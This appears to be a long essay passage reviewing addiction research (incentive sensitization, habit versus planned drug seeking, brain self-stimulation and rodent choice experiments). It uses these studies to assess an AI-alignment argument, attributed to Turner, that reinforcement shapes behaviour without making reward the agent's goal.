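The salt experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that wanting is always a desire for reward. The lever had brought the rats only disgust, so they could not have been seeking a reward they had previously got from it. They wanted the lever, or the salt it signaled. However, salt hunger is innate and drug craving is not, so the experiment shows that animals can want something that has never rewarded them, but it is not direct evidence about drugs.

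### Rats that sought out a painful object

Wanting can also attach to something that hurts. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) stimulated the central amygdala, a brain region that helps give things motivational importance. They used optogenetics, in which a virus makes brain cells respond to light. In one experiment, rats could choose between sugar and intravenous cocaine. For some rats, a laser stimulated the amygdala whenever they earned sugar, and for others, whenever they earned cocaine. By the fourth day, the rats were choosing the laser-paired reward 87% of the time. Control rats, whose cells did not respond to the light, chose the two rewards about equally often.

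The researchers then replaced the reward with a metal rod that gave a shock when touched. The laser came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. When a barrier blocked the way, these rats climbed over it about five times a session to reach the rod. They also poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks.

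The rats still flinched at each shock, so the stimulation had probably not made the rod painless. They didn't seem to want the pain either. They sniffed closely at the rod and sometimes held a paw back before getting too near. Warlow and colleagues conclude that the rats were attracted to the rod itself and got shocked as a result of touching it.

Only 7 of 29 rats in the 2020 study would work for the laser alone, which counts against the simpler explanation that the rats wanted the laser and put up with the shocks to get it. Nguyen and Berridge tested this explanation more thoroughly in *Wanting what hurts* (2025). The table gives the average number of touches per session for rats whose laser activated only amygdala cells with D1 receptors.

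| Rod | Laser | Stimulated rats | Control rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives shocks | On | 14.5 | 1.8 |
| Gives shocks | Off | 2.1 | Not significantly different |
| Harmless | On | 19.8 | 25.8 |
| Harmless | Off | 19.0 | 24.0 |

Sessions with the shock rod stopped at 20 shocks, so its figures are not comparable with those for the harmless rod. But turning the laser on barely changed how often rats touched the harmless rod, which would be strange if they wanted the laser. They could also have had the laser without any shocks by sitting next to the shock rod and not touching it, but Nguyen and Berridge report that no rat did this.

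Other results from the same study are less favourable to this conclusion. This time, 24 of the 35 rats compared worked for the laser alone, some of them more than a thousand times in a session. These rats also touched the shock rod somewhat more. In the D1 group, they averaged 17.1 shocks, against 13.8 for the four rats that would not work for the laser. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few animals the study could easily have missed a real effect. Wanting the stimulation may partly explain the behaviour of some rats, but it can't fully explain why the 11 that refused the laser by itself kept returning to the rod.

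### Doses people could not feel, and urges from a medicine

Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment that comes close to showing wanting without pleasure in people. Cocaine users could press one of two buttons to receive an injection. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too low to cause any noticeable pleasure or arousal, or any measurable change in the heart and circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Fischman, one of the researchers, reported that they often insisted they were sampling both equally. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a low dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but they would not work for a real placebo.

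Conscious pleasure can't explain these choices. The users also don't seem to have had reward as their goal, since they didn't know they were favouring anything. Reinforcement appears to have strengthened a button press without giving the person a new aim, which is how Turner thinks reward works. But Turner defines a reward optimizer by its choices rather than its beliefs, and the users chose only between a drug that might trigger the reward signal and salt water that would not. The experiment therefore can't show whether they preferred cocaine or the signal.

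Some medicines for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges. In some patients these grow into compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. By contrast, Parkinson's patients who take no medication are less prone to addiction than other people. The medicine stimulates the receptors whether or not a patient gambles, so a patient who wanted only that stimulation would have no reason to gamble. Patients who gamble compulsively seem to have come to want the gambling itself.

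Other patients do crave the medicine. They take far more than their prescribed dose of L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. The craving can be strongest just after a dose, which relief from withdrawal would not explain. These patients don't necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do. In one imaging study, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released correlated with how compulsively they wanted it but not with how much they liked it. They are the human cases closest to wanting the reward signal, but they still learned to want a particular pill.

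### Is the theory right about human addiction?

Most of the best experiments are on rats, and critics have mostly questioned whether human addiction works the same way. Both shock-rod studies come from Berridge's laboratory, and the people who proposed the theory also wrote the thirty-year review of it.

The theory requires the dopamine system to become more reactive with drug use, but some brain scans of people who had stopped using cocaine showed a weaker dopamine response to a stimulant. Robinson and Berridge reply that drug users learn where drugs are available and don't expect them in a hospital scanner. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically start to crave a cigarette only towards the end of a long flight. Researchers found a sensitized dopamine response more easily when they let cocaine users prepare the drug with their usual equipment.

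The evidence is weaker for opioids. In one study of people addicted to heroin, a 50 mg dose made them euphoric but had no measurable effect on dopamine in the striatum. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that these people were taking methadone and were scanned 24 hours after a dose of it, when tolerance can hide sensitization. They add that this kind of scan is insensitive. In another study, morphine changed the scan reading by only 8–9%, but a 10% change can correspond to a fivefold rise in dopamine. The heroin result also supports the part of their theory that separates pleasure from dopamine, since people felt intense pleasure with no detectable dopamine release.

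The replies are plausible, but together they can explain away almost any negative scan. A fairer test would scan people several weeks after their last dose, in a setting they associate with the drug. The better human evidence is that drug cues trigger unusually strong activity in the same brain circuits in addicted people, in some studies even after decades of use.

Other researchers think addiction is mainly an attempt to escape misery. George Koob has done most to develop this view, in which the brain opposes a drug's pleasant effect with an unpleasant one that grows with repeated use, until the person takes the drug mostly to stop feeling bad. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for relief, but they doubt that this is the main problem, because people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. In a study of cocaine users, withdrawal was fairly mild, and the researchers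 found no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days. Robinson and Berridge also suggest that withdrawal itself makes drug cues more attractive, so distress may drive drug use partly by increasing wanting.

A third criticism is that many addicted people enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge say the theory never required liking to fall, only that wanting should increase more than liking, though they accept some blame for the confusion because a diagram in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. A study that followed drinkers for ten years fits this account. Among those who developed an alcohol problem, wanting rose while liking "remained high and stable". But pleasure then remains a possible motive for many addicted people, even if it can't explain the increase in wanting.

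### Which of the three do they want?

Pleasure is the least convincing of the three answers for compulsive addiction in general. It doesn't explain why people choose doses they can't feel, or why craving grows when enjoyment doesn't. It is still a good answer for some people, particularly if relief from misery counts as pleasure.

The evidence fits wanting the drug and its cues much better than wanting the reward signal. The brain attaches incentive salience to whatever it associates with a dopamine surge, which for a drug user means the drug, the equipment and the act of taking it. Users sometimes "chase ghosts", as Robinson and Berridge put it, hunting for pebbles that look like lumps of the drug. Someone who wanted to raise their dopamine by any means would have no particular reason to do this.

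But the theory doesn't rule out wanting the signal. In the 1993 paper, incentive salience could attach to mental representations as well as to things in view. A person who often thought about their own reward system while taking drugs might therefore come to want its activity, much as Turner's diner could come to want reward. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

Turner's pizza test is hard to run with dopamine, because dopamine drives present wanting as well as learning. The shock-rod rats lost interest in the rod almost as soon as the researchers turned off the laser. They may have wanted the stimulation all along, or they may have wanted the rod until turning off the laser stopped the wanting. Offering the stimulation without the rod is more informative. In the first study 22 of 29 rats would not work for the stimulation alone, and neither would 11 of 35 in the second,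 so those rats do not look like reward optimizers. The rest might be, though nobody made them choose between the laser and the rod.

The laser is also an imperfect stand-in for reward. When Warlow and colleagues paired it with an inescapable foot shock, the laser made the rats more afraid. It seems to intensify whatever motivation the situation produces, so refusing to work for it is not quite the same as refusing reward.

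Someone who thinks addiction refutes Turner could accept all of this and deny that it matters. Warlow and colleagues made rats addicted to either sugar or cocaine by choosing which reward to pair with a laser. The objects were interchangeable, and the brain activity that accompanied them determined the rats' behaviour. If an animal will pursue anything that comes with the right brain activity, even a rod that shocks it, one could reasonably call it a reward-seeker and treat its apparent interest in sugar or metal rods as a detail.

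This reading is too broad because it would make everyone who learns from reward a reward-seeker, and addiction would no longer be a special counterexample. Reward also determined what Turner's diner came to care about, and the diner would have developed a taste for something else if something else had triggered the reward. Turner's claim was about what agents aim at, and two agents with the same history of reward can have different aims.

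If a stronger source of reward became available, such as an electrode, a reward optimizer that understood what it did would want it immediately. A person with a sensitized craving for cocaine would, like Redish's agent, have to try it first. But after enough exposure to the strongest sources of reward, the two might behave in much the same way. The opposing reading therefore has some practical force, because knowing that the person never aimed at reward would do little to help predict their behavior.

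## Is compulsive drug-seeking a habit or a plan?

According to one influential account of addiction, long-term users often take drugs out of *habit*, without any goal. A situation triggers the behaviour, regardless of how much they now value its outcome. According to a rival account, addicted people pursue the drug deliberately, and often with considerable skill. The difference matters for Turner's claim because past reward can create a habit without becoming the person's goal, whereas a plan requires a goal, such as obtaining a drug, a pleasure or a reward signal.

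### Making the outcome worthless

Researchers distinguish habits from goal-directed actions with a test called *outcome devaluation*. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter lets it eat some pellets in a different cage and then makes it ill, so that it no longer wants them. The rat then goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing. If it was pressing to get pellets, it should press much less than a rat that still likes them. If the sight of the lever triggers pressing, it should press about as much as before.

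The lever has to deliver nothing during the test, because if the rat found that pressing brings something nasty, that experience would weaken even a habit. Habits can change, but only after the animal has experienced the new outcome. A model-free learner has the same limitation.

A gentler method is to let the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. Before each test they had 45 minutes of free access to either that flavour or another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been earning, so they were still pressing for the outcome.

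Drugs are harder to devalue. Everitt (2014) explains in *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* that illness does not easily put a rat off a drug it receives through a vein, and that a rat already full of cocaine is so stimulated that its lever-pressing is hard to interpret. Many experiments therefore use two levers. Pressing a "seeking" lever brings out a "taking" lever, which delivers cocaine. Researchers make the taking lever worthless by letting the rat press it for days without getting cocaine, then test whether the rat still presses the seeking lever.

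### From choice to habit to compulsion

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins developed the main habit account. In their account, people first take a drug because they value its effects. With repetition, the places and equipment associated with the drug begin to trigger drug-seeking directly. In some vulnerable people, the front of the brain then loses its ability to interrupt the habit, and drug use becomes compulsive.

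Everitt and Robbins think that as this happens, control over drug-seeking also moves from the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, to the dorsal striatum above it. Within the dorsal striatum, the inner (dorsomedial) part supports goal-directed seeking and the outer (dorsolateral) part supports habits. Each region can influence the dopamine neurons that supply the next, which would allow a drug's effects to spread.

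Some of the best evidence comes from rats trained to press a lever for alcohol. Early in training, they pressed less after drinking their fill, unless the researchers had inactivated the dorsomedial striatum. After eight weeks of training, they no longer cut back when full, but inactivating the dorsolateral striatum made them respond to the alcohol's lower value again. Another group found the same effect in rats with long training on cocaine. So the rats could still act on what the drug was worth to them, but something in the dorsolateral striatum had been overriding that ability.

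Rats also seem to form habits faster for alcohol and cocaine than for food. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, counts four experiments in which rats earned a drug and food in separate sessions, and devaluation made them work less for the food but not for the drug. Everitt still distinguishes addiction from habit, since frequent repetition makes most behaviour habitual, including behaviour that earns food. In his view, the important feature of addiction is that some individuals cannot regain control of the habit.

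Not all rats form the habit. In *Assessment of Cell-Type-Specific Excitatory Synaptic Strength in the Dorsolateral Striatum*, Veros, Timm and colleagues (2026) trained 32 rats on the two-lever cocaine task and classed a rat as habitual if it still pressed the seeking lever at least 80% as often as usual after devaluation. Twelve rats were habitual, 17 were goal-directed and 3 fell in between. The researchers expected the habitual rats to have stronger connections onto cells in the dorsolateral striatum, as others had found with food habits. They found no difference in how strongly the receiving cells responded, though they saw preliminary signs of a change on the sending side. It is still unclear how cocaine shifts control to this region, if it does.

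### Cocaine users and worthless points

Karen Ersche and colleagues (2016; annotated in Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*) gave the devaluation test to 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 people with no history of chronic drug or alcohol abuse. Over 96 trials, participants learned which responses to pictures of animals earned points towards a cash reward. The researchers then told them that some outcomes no longer earned points and asked them to respond only for outcomes that still did. The cocaine users responded significantly more often than the other group to pictures whose outcomes no longer earned points, but about equally often to the rest. They also did worse on a separate test of memory and restraint, but this did not fully explain the difference.

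In a second task, pictures signaled an electric shock to one wrist, which participants could prevent by pressing a pedal on that side. The researchers then disconnected one wrist and made sure that participants knew. The cocaine users had formed stronger habits than the others when working for points, but this time they made no more unnecessary responses, even after extra training.

Neither task involved cocaine, so Ersche and colleagues measured a general tendency to form habits. Cocaine addiction accounted for about 13% of the variation in habitual responding. A fuller model that included other traits accounted for 31%, and its strongest predictors were poor learning during training and stressful life events. The experiment shows that people with cocaine addiction can be slow to drop a response that is no longer rewarded, but it doesn't show whether their drug-seeking works the same way.

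### The case for a plan

Hogarth argues that in most cases drug-seeking does not become a habit. Hogarth collected 11 devaluation tests on drug users from seven papers and found that only three supported the habit account. Ersche's experiment supplied two of the 11 tests, the points task, which supported the habit account, and the shock task, which did not. In all three supporting tests, the participants who seemed more habitual also knew less about the rules of the task. Someone who hasn't learned which response leads to which outcome can't tell which response to drop when an outcome loses its value, and Hogarth suspects that these participants had disengaged from the task.

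A second kind of test, the two-step task, compares model-free with model-based choice. A participant picks one of two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own second pair of symbols 70% of the time and to the other symbol's pair 30% of the time. Suppose the participant picks a symbol, gets the pair it rarely leads to, and wins. A model-free learner will tend to pick the same symbol again because a win followed it, while a model-based learner will switch because the other symbol is more likely to lead back to the winning pair. By Hogarth's count, four of nine such comparisons were reported to show a shift away from planning in drug users or in people with more severe dependence. One of those four results was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for differences in mental speed.

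Hogarth's more direct evidence comes from smokers who chose between earning points for tobacco and points for chocolate. If they had just smoked as much as they wanted, seen health warnings or taken a nicotine nasal spray, they immediately chose tobacco less often, without first finding it disappointing. In another experiment, researchers let smokers smoke their fill, then put some in a good mood and others in a bad one. The good-mood group chose tobacco less than before. In the bad-mood group, those whose mood had actually worsened chose it more, despite having just smoked. Similarly, rats that went into heroin withdrawal immediately worked harder for heroin in a test that delivered none.

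Hogarth concludes that distress raises the value that people expect from a drug, temporarily putting it above work, family and their own wish to quit. On this view, relapse is a choice that the person would reject in a better mood. But only three of the 11 devaluation tests devalued a drug, and all three used tobacco with young adult smokers. The tests on people dependent on cocaine or in treatment used snacks, soft drinks, points or shocks, so none of them tested whether a severely addicted person would stop seeking their own drug if it lost its value. Hogarth also acknowledges that in many studies, people with more severe alcohol dependence did not respond more strongly to bad moods. The effect of mood is clearest in people who have psychiatric symptoms or say they use drugs to cope.

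### Rats with a new puzzle every day

A habit is a fixed response to a familiar situation, but buying illegal drugs often means finding money, finding a seller and negotiating, under conditions that change daily. The psychologist Stephen Tiffany pointed out in 1990 that someone who must find a new way to get heroin each day "would never be able to fully automatize those components" of their drug use. Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues set out to reproduce this situation in the laboratory in *Are cocaine-seeking “habits” necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?* (2017).

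The 34 rats faced a new puzzle on each of 20 days. One puzzle required a rat to press a lever exactly four times, wait for a tone and then turn a wheel twice. An extra press, or a poke into the nose hole instead of a turn of the wheel, reset the puzzle. A rat that solved it got five minutes with another lever that delivered cocaine, followed by a 25-minute wait. The rats improved during each day but were still right only about 45% of the time by the end, and they started each day no better than they had started the day before. They nevertheless took more cocaine and worked harder for it as the weeks went by, and after a week without cocaine they returned to the lever when they saw a light that had accompanied the drug. These changes were generally largest in a minority of the rats.

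After four weeks, the researchers blocked dopamine receptors in different parts of the striatum. This reduced cocaine-seeking when done in the core of the nucleus accumbens but not in the dorsolateral striatum, where a low dose increased it. On the Everitt and Robbins account, control should have moved to the dorsolateral striatum if these rats were becoming addicted through habit.

Singer and colleagues concluded that rats can develop addiction-like behaviour without a habit of seeking the drug. But they never tested whether the rats would work less for cocaine after it was devalued. They ran that test only on 12 other rats, which solved similar puzzles for sweet pellets and worked less after eating their fill. The cocaine rats nearly stopped working when the tones were missing, which the researchers took as a sign that the rats were sensitive to consequences. The rats would also have stopped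 if the tones had come to trigger their responses. The last step, pressing the cocaine lever, was the same every day, so it could have become habitual even if the puzzle-solving did not.

### Replies from habit theorists

Everitt had already separated seeking a drug from taking it, and a person can plan the seeking and do the taking by habit. A smoker may drive across town for cigarettes and later light one after a meal without deciding to. Everitt also argues that craving often predicts drug use poorly. Craving may sometimes be an explanation people give themselves when a habit has started but no drug is available. Since stress promotes habits, Hogarth's mood experiments may have a second explanation. For someone who has always smoked when upset, being upset could itself trigger the habit.

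Hogarth had argued that rats usually show habits only when they have one lever, whereas drug users always have other things they could do. But in Vandaele and colleagues' *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* (2020), rats choosing between cocaine and saccharin mostly preferred the saccharin, and went on preferring it after the researchers had devalued it. In an earlier experiment by the same group, described in *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (2025), rats with free access to water kept choosing water over the alternative and often did not drink it. Having a choice therefore doesn't prevent habits. However, the habit in both experiments was for the harmless option, so neither shows that drugs are especially habit-forming.

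*Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* (2023) gives better support for the habit account. It used a new method of devaluing intravenous cocaine, letting rats have their fill of it, and found that the rats that kept taking cocaine despite shocks tended to be those with inflexible habits. However, *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (2016) reported that rats previously given cocaine responded normally to devaluation when the conditions discouraged habits, so cocaine had not removed their ability to act on consequences.

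Some researchers reject the choice between the two accounts. *Does compulsion explain addiction?* (Andreas Heinz and colleagues, 2024) argued that the brain regions behind habitual and goal-directed behaviour overlap too much for a strict division. It also contrasted addiction with obsessive-compulsive disorder, but *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* (Ersche, 2024) objected that this overlooked much that the two conditions have in common. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues replied in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change* (2025) that they had never denied that drug use can become habitual. They think that habits and goal-directed choices differ by degree, and that an addicted person may have a habitual bias towards the drug in some circumstances, such as under stress, without losing the general ability to pursue goals.

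### Do the human tests measure habits at all?

The devaluation test may be unreliable in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, trained 107 students for one or three days to press keys for money. They then changed one outcome so that it cost the students money instead of earning it. If repetition builds habits, the students who trained for three days should have found it harder to stop. The extra training made no difference, and most students in both groups adjusted. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

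Two earlier teams had used snacks instead of money, and most of their participants did not press less after eating their fill. Both teams inferred that a single day of training was enough to create habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that apparent habits were more common among people who had not really gone off the snacks. Those people may have kept pressing because they still wanted the food.

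This helps Hogarth's argument by offering another explanation for apparent habits, but it also makes Hogarth's count of tests less convincing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that ordinary laboratory tests give people enough time to override a habit, and that habits show up when people have to respond very quickly. If so, the eight tests in which drug users looked no more habitual than anyone else are weak evidence about what happens when someone reaches for a cigarette while thinking about something else.

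*Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (van Timmeren and Clark, 2026), a review, gives the habit account little further support. Van Timmeren and Clark found no devaluation tests on problem gamblers. In three of the six two-step studies they found, problem gamblers planned less than other people. But in another, 30 regular slot-machine players did the task in both a casino and a café, and they planned more in the casino, where familiar cues should have triggered their habits. Van Timmeren and Clark write that habit theory "should not be regarded as accepted doctrine" even for drugs. Yet *Beyond the brain circuit*, a September 2026 review, still calls the shift from goal-directed to habitual and then compulsive use a defining feature of addiction.

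The evidence best fits a mixture, in which people plan how to get drugs and do some of the rest by habit. It is hard to see how someone could find a new seller or raise money in a new way by habit alone. Habit more convincingly explains why people take a drug that is already at hand, and why they start using again without having decided to. Cue-triggered wanting could also explain some of these lapses.

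### What a habit or a plan would mean for Turner's claim

The REINFORCE formula describes a drug habit almost exactly. A person acting purely from habit is aiming at neither reward nor the drug. If the drug lost its effect overnight, the person would keep taking it until experience weakened the habit. On the habit account, even experience no longer weakens the habit in the compulsive stage, so the person would be neither pursuing reward nor learning normally from it.

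Habitual drug use is thus good evidence for one part of Turner's claim, that reward can shape behaviour without becoming its target, but poor evidence for shard theory as a whole, because shards are supposed to do more than habits can. The juice shard, for example, inclines the child towards whatever plan they expect to end in juice, which is goal-directed behaviour and should respond to devaluation.

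Planned drug-seeking looks more like a shard, but a troubling one, because reinforcement has produced a goal that a person can use their whole intelligence to pursue and that can override most of their other goals. The drug they seek is also very close to the cause of the reward signal, since it acts directly on the brain's reward machinery.

Turner could set planned drug-seeking aside by appealing to the 2023 note on model-free methods, but the essay would then not cover addicted people who act with foresight. The essay was meant to reassure people about capable agents, and addicted people who plan ahead resemble those agents more closely than habitual users do.

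The devaluation test can show that someone expects an outcome and acts on its present value, but not which feature of the outcome they value, so it can't show whether a planner wants the drug or the signal. Smokers who choose less tobacco after a nicotine spray may have wanted cigarettes only as a means to nicotine's effects, or the spray may have removed a craving for cigarettes themselves. Hogarth's account suggests that many people seek relief, but relief, like pleasure, is not the same as a prediction error.

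A more direct test would make the signal itself the outcome and then try to devalue it. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013), mice pressed a lever that activated their dopamine neurons with a laser. When the researchers swapped the working lever with a dummy, all three mice tested followed the stimulation to its new place, and an attempt to sate the mice did not slow their pressing. With food, a failure to slow down would suggest a habit, but with stimulation it could also mean that the mice never got enough. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Millard, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the way animals mentally represent such stimulation depends on its frequency. An animal might therefore treat a strong artificial burst as a goal without treating the brain's ordinary learning signal as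 one.

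## How often do drugs or direct brain stimulation take over behaviour?

Every addictive drug does more to the brain than raise its reward signal. Stimulating the brain with electrodes or lasers comes closer to raising that signal alone, and laboratory animals have worked for such stimulation in experiments since 1954. Some gave up food and endured pain to keep receiving it. Drugs lead to such sacrifices less often, especially when another worthwhile reward is available.

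### Rats that stimulated their own brains

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect by accident, when an electrode missed its target and the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a mild shock to the brain. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats would press a lever for this stimulation with no other reward. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, reprints Olds's account of a test on a rat that had gone 24 hours without food. A T-shaped maze had food at the end of both arms and stimulation halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to run to the halfway point and always stopped there, so it never reached the food.

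Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described rats that pressed a lever for brain stimulation up to 7,000 times an hour. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats would cross a floor that gave stronger shocks to reach the lever than hungry rats would to reach food. Olds also trained rats to run a maze for stimulation. Their first run of the day, before they had received any stimulation, took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 on the fourth, so leftover excitement from the last burst can't explain the improvement. The rats seem to have learned that the end of the maze was worth reaching, though the maze may also have triggered the running as a habit.

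Stimulation took over other rats' behaviour less completely. A rat with an electrode near the front of its brain pressed the lever 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours. The first rat to use a lever pressed it about seven more times after Olds turned off the current, then went to sleep. Most people addicted to heroin keep wanting it for longer than that after their supply stops.

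Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, reported that rats would starve themselves for brain stimulation. To see how general this was, Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested 16 rats already known to press for stimulation. In one part of the experiment, the rats could get food only during a daily 30-minute session, and in another part, they could get water only during such a session. For four days of each part, a second lever delivered stimulation. Eight rats almost completely neglected both food and water, and the other eight kept pressing for them.

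The position of the electrode explained which rats deprived themselves. In seven of the eight that did, it was in the medial forebrain bundle, a dense tract of fibres connecting the midbrain with regions further forward. In the eighth, it was in the ventral tegmental area. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle. Rossi and Stutz then recorded when each rat stimulated itself and replayed the same pattern of stimulation while only the food or water lever worked. The rats pressed for food and water about as much as usual, so the stimulation had not removed their hunger or thirst.

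This is closer to Turner's pizza test than most drug experiments are, because the rats chose stimulation alone over food. But a rat that had only learned a very high value for one lever, as Redish's simulated agent does for its drug, would have made the same choice. Olds estimated that the electrode also fired cells at least half a millimetre away, so the rats may have been working for something other than the dopamine signal.

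### People with electrodes

In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a few patients buttons that stimulated their own brains. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes a 24-year-old man, known as B-19, who pressed about 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the session ended. He reported pleasure, alertness and warmth. But Heath's earlier paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concluded from two other patients that people also press at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

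Heath's reports need to be read with caution. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) points out that a 1963 paper from the group never says that its subject agreed to the experiment or understood its purpose. B-19 was a gay man whom Heath was trying to make heterosexual.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a later case, a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged for someone to limit her access, then soon demanded the device back.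 Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

She seems a clearer example of someone wanting stimulation for its own sake than any drug user, since there was no drug to want. She may have wanted the erotic feeling, though, and the electrode was not in the dopamine system. Her requests for help also suggest that she still had other goals, even if her desire for stimulation kept overriding them. The case doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because doctors publish striking cases rather than uneventful ones.

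### Mice that fired their own dopamine neurons

Optogenetics, the technique that Warlow and colleagues used on the amygdala, removes much of the uncertainty about which cells are active. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) applied it to dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of mice. Pressing a lever turned on a cue light and, five seconds later, a laser that made the neurons fire in bursts like those natural rewards produce. Over 12 days, all the mice learned to press the lever for this stimulation, and they were soon reaching the limit of 80 stimulations within the first hour.

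The behaviour resembled drug-taking in other ways. A month after their last session, the mice pressed the lever eagerly even though it only turned on the light. Injecting them with cocaine beforehand made them press less for the laser, which suggests that the drug and the laser act on the same circuits.

The researchers then added a foot shock to every third stimulation. Of 34 mice, 23 cut their self-stimulation by less than a fifth, 10 cut it by more than four fifths, and one fell in between. They ran the same test on mice that worked for cocaine or for sugar, and a later study from the same laboratory, *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, repeated the cocaine version.

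| What the mice worked for | Mice tested | Kept going despite shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine stimulation | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Cocaine, 2015 | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Cocaine, later study | 35 | 8 (23%) |
| Sugar | 13 | 0 |

The researchers had set the shock strong enough to stop mice from working for sugar, and these mice were not hungry, so the zero for sugar was expected. A weaker shock would probably have raised every figure in the table. The gap between cocaine and direct stimulation matters more. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that stimulating dopamine neurons selectively may be much more addictive than any drug, because drugs have other effects that work against addiction. However, they could not match a dose of laser light to a dose of cocaine, and the laser acts faster.

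In a follow-up, 60% of mice kept going and 40% gave up, according to Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018). The persistent mice had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions, to the dorsal striatum. Weakening these connections made persistent mice less willing to risk a shock, and strengthening them made mice that had given up start again. Each change lasted six days. A different group also found that mice divide into those that persist and those that stop (*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*).

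Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) notes that the mice in the follow-up were genetically identical. They also had nearly the same training, so neither an inherited weakness nor an obvious difference in exposure explains why they differed. This makes the causes of susceptibility look harder to find than Turner assumed in suggesting that a designer could remove them. But once the researchers had found the right connection, they could reduce the behaviour, as Turner would have predicted.

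### Cocaine against sugar and company

Rats also differ in how they respond to cocaine. In *Evidence for Addiction-like Behavior in the Rat*, Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues (2004) let rats take cocaine for about three months. They then measured whether the rats kept trying to get the drug when a signal indicated it was unavailable, how hard they would work for a dose, and whether they continued despite shocks. About 17% met the criterion on all three measures. This study is the usual source for the claim that roughly one rat in five becomes addicted.

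The figure depends partly on how the researchers defined the criteria. A rat met each one by scoring in roughly the top third of the group, so at most about a third of rats could have met all three. If the three measures had been unrelated, only about 4% would have. The study is good evidence that these behaviours tend to occur in the same animals, but it doesn't establish an absolute rate of addiction.

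In most such experiments, the rat can take the drug or do nothing. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir and colleagues (2007) gave rats a choice between a lever for intravenous cocaine and one for water sweetened with saccharin. According to the review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, 94% of the rats preferred the sweet water. Neither larger doses of cocaine nor a history of escalating cocaine use reversed the preference. Some rats that at first strongly preferred cocaine switched to the sweet water.

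A follow-up, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, required up to 16 times as many lever presses for sweet water as for cocaine, to find the point at which each rat would take either. It also reviewed several years of experiments and found that even among rats with the heaviest past cocaine use, fewer than 15% chose cocaine. Vandaele and colleagues later showed that the preference for saccharin can become a habit, so a rat may not compare the two options each time it chooses sweet water.

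Rats also tend to choose company over drugs. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro and colleagues (2018) offered rats a choice between a dose of methamphetamine or heroin and a minute or so with another rat. Nearly always, they chose the other rat, even if they had met criteria for addiction-like behaviour. *What does a dollar mean to you?*, a paper on treatment, describes a similar result with cocaine, but adds that the preference did not hold when the company came after a long delay or with a punishment. According to the review *Friend of the Devil*, rats living in groups took less cocaine if their cagemates had never had any.

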